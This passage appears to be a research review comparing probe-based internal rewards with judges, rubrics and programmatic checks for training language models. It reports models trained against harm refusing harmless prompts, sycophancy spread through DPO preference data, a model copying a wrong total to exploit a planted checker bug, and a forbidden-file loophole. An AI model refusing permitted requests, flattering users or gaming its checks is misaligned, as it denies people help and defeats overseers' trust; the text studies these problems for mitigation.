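| RAFT with the judge's ranking | 0.24 / 0.69 | 0.75 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Gradient through a probe's score | 0.21 / 0.30 | 0.22 / 0.26 | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.52 |
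| Internal reward, frozen reader | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.67 / 0.81 | 0.84 / 0.85 |

The internal reward reduced harm the most, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On the safe prompts used to select the final models, the share answered fell from 98% to 80% for Mistral and to 86% for Llama. The researchers chose the least harmful version that answered at least 80% of these prompts and kept at least 95% of its general ability. This rule allowed more refusals in exchange for less harm, down to the 80% limit that Mistral reached. A stricter limit might have reduced the advantage over DPO.

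The comparison also favoured the internal reward in other ways. The researchers tried many reward strengths and other settings for it, but report one configuration each for DPO and RAFT. They ran each setting with only one seed. They also changed the training method along with the source of the signal, because the internal reward used reinforcement learning and gave separate credit to every token:

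penalty for a token = harm at that token + γ × harm at the next + γ² × harm at the one after, and so on

If γ is 0.5 and only the third token is harmful, with a score of 4, the penalties for the first three tokens are 1, 2 and 4. Training can therefore focus on the point where the answer became harmful, whereas the judge gave only one score for each whole answer.

When γ was low enough to cover only the next one or two tokens, the typical forced-opening score on JailbreakBench was between 0.05 and 0.12. When it covered about 100 tokens, the score was between 0.33 and 0.47. Replacing the difference of means with other probes also raised the score on Llama, from 0.02 to between 0.32 and 0.44, close to DPO's 0.46. So the result supports a particular internal reward with well-chosen settings, but doesn't show that internal rewards in general beat a judge. A better test would use the judge's scores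 as the reward in the same reinforcement-learning method, with as much tuning.

Longer training made the side effects worse. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, the harmfulness score was still 0.01, but the models answered only 40% and 58% of the safe prompts, respectively. The reward discouraged harm but did not encourage useful answers, much like a rubric that leaves out a criterion.

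### Sycophancy spread across the training data

The strongest case for using internals comes from a problem that nobody could find in individual examples. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3, an open model with published training data, by telling it that its correct answers to multiple-choice questions were wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

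Most of the increase came from preference pairs in which a large Qwen model had written every preferred answer and a very small one had written every rejected answer. The large model gave in to such challenges 22.5 times as often. DPO teaches a model to imitate the difference between the two sets of answers, and this apparently included the difference in sycophancy. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the trained model's sycophancy rose with

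ln(sycophancy rate of the preferred teacher / sycophancy rate of the rejected teacher)

This is about 3.1 for the original pair and zero for two equally sycophantic teachers. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the trained model gave in only 0.6% of the time.

Yet the training data contained almost no visible sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. Fel and colleagues had a language model look for sycophantic answers. It flagged less than 1% of the data, and it flagged more rejected answers than preferred ones. A rubric or judge that scored one answer at a time would have had little sycophancy to penalise.

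Some internal methods failed for the same reason. Blank and colleagues used a probe to choose up to 60,000 examples to remove, but removing them had little effect. Fel and colleagues found that filtering, reward penalties and inoculation prompting reduced sycophancy only by giving up a similar share of what DPO had taught, much as lowering the learning rate would.

Penalising how much the model's preferences relied on the sycophancy direction worked better. Sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, and the model kept DPO's improvements on six benchmarks. Only the version that multiplies the gradient by the concept's component succeeded; other reliance penalties did little. Preventative steering with the same direction had some success.

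Developers could also address the cause without reading activations. Training produced less sycophancy when a GPT model chose the preferred and rejected answers from a varied pool of models than when the answers came from the Qwen pair alone. However, more capable teachers also tended to be more sycophantic, so a pair with equal sycophancy rates might teach the model less. Even the reliance penalty required known correct answers, because Fel and colleagues found the sycophancy direction by comparing conversations where the model kept a correct answer with ones where it abandoned one.

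### Where a program can check the answer

Probes have less to offer when a program can check the answer. In the small arithmetic experiment mentioned earlier, the planted bug made the checking program accept the total you get by treating every minus sign as a plus. The model learned to exploit this only after the researcher printed the wrong total in the prompt, added an example of copying it and made the sums harder. Within about five updates, the model was copying the wrong total every time.

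A probe detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the number in the prompt caught every case. Even the size of the answer gave an AUROC of 0.98, because ignoring minus signs makes the total larger. Before the model began to write, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565, too low to give a useful early warning. When the researcher changed the program to require several lines of working, the model solved the sums honestly and didn't learn to fake the working. Repairing the program was enough to stop the cheating here, but a small model with one planted bug is weak evidence about subtler cheating.

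The Countdown experiment also leaves open whether internal penalties work better than an explicit one. A program can easily record whether a model opens a forbidden file, so developers could subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever it does. Fel and colleagues compared their internal penalties with discarding those rollouts, but not with this simpler penalty. One advantage of their difference of means over such a rule is that they didn't need to describe the Countdown loophole in advance. They obtained the difference from examples of honest and dishonest solutions to general software tasks.

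### When each approach is the better choice

A program is the best source of reward when it can check the result and developers can close the loopholes they find. A probe can still help by estimating the baseline, as in POISE, or by flagging suspicious rollouts for review.

Rubrics suit goals that experts can break down into specific requirements, especially when outsiders need to challenge those requirements. Developers should use a strong judge, deduct points for errors and padding, and regularly ask other judges to compare whole answers without the rubric. If people can recognise a better answer but can't say what makes it better, a learned reward model is more suitable, perhaps with named features so that developers can look for unwanted preferences. Written principles make more sense for broad standards that apply to many kinds of prompt, provided the judge understands them well enough.

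An internal reward is worth considering when checking the text is too expensive and a probe remains accurate on the kinds of text that training produces. The model should also have an acceptable alternative to the penalised behaviour. Combining the probe with an explicit reward for doing the task well is safer, because a model that is only penalised for harm can avoid the penalty by refusing to help. A reliance penalty can address the reasons behind a model's choice when no individual answer looks wrong, but it needs examples that separate the unwanted reason from legitimate ones.

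When a probe is the only reliable way to detect a behaviour such as deception, developers have a strong reason to train with an explicit reward, even if it costs more, and keep the probe for checking the model.
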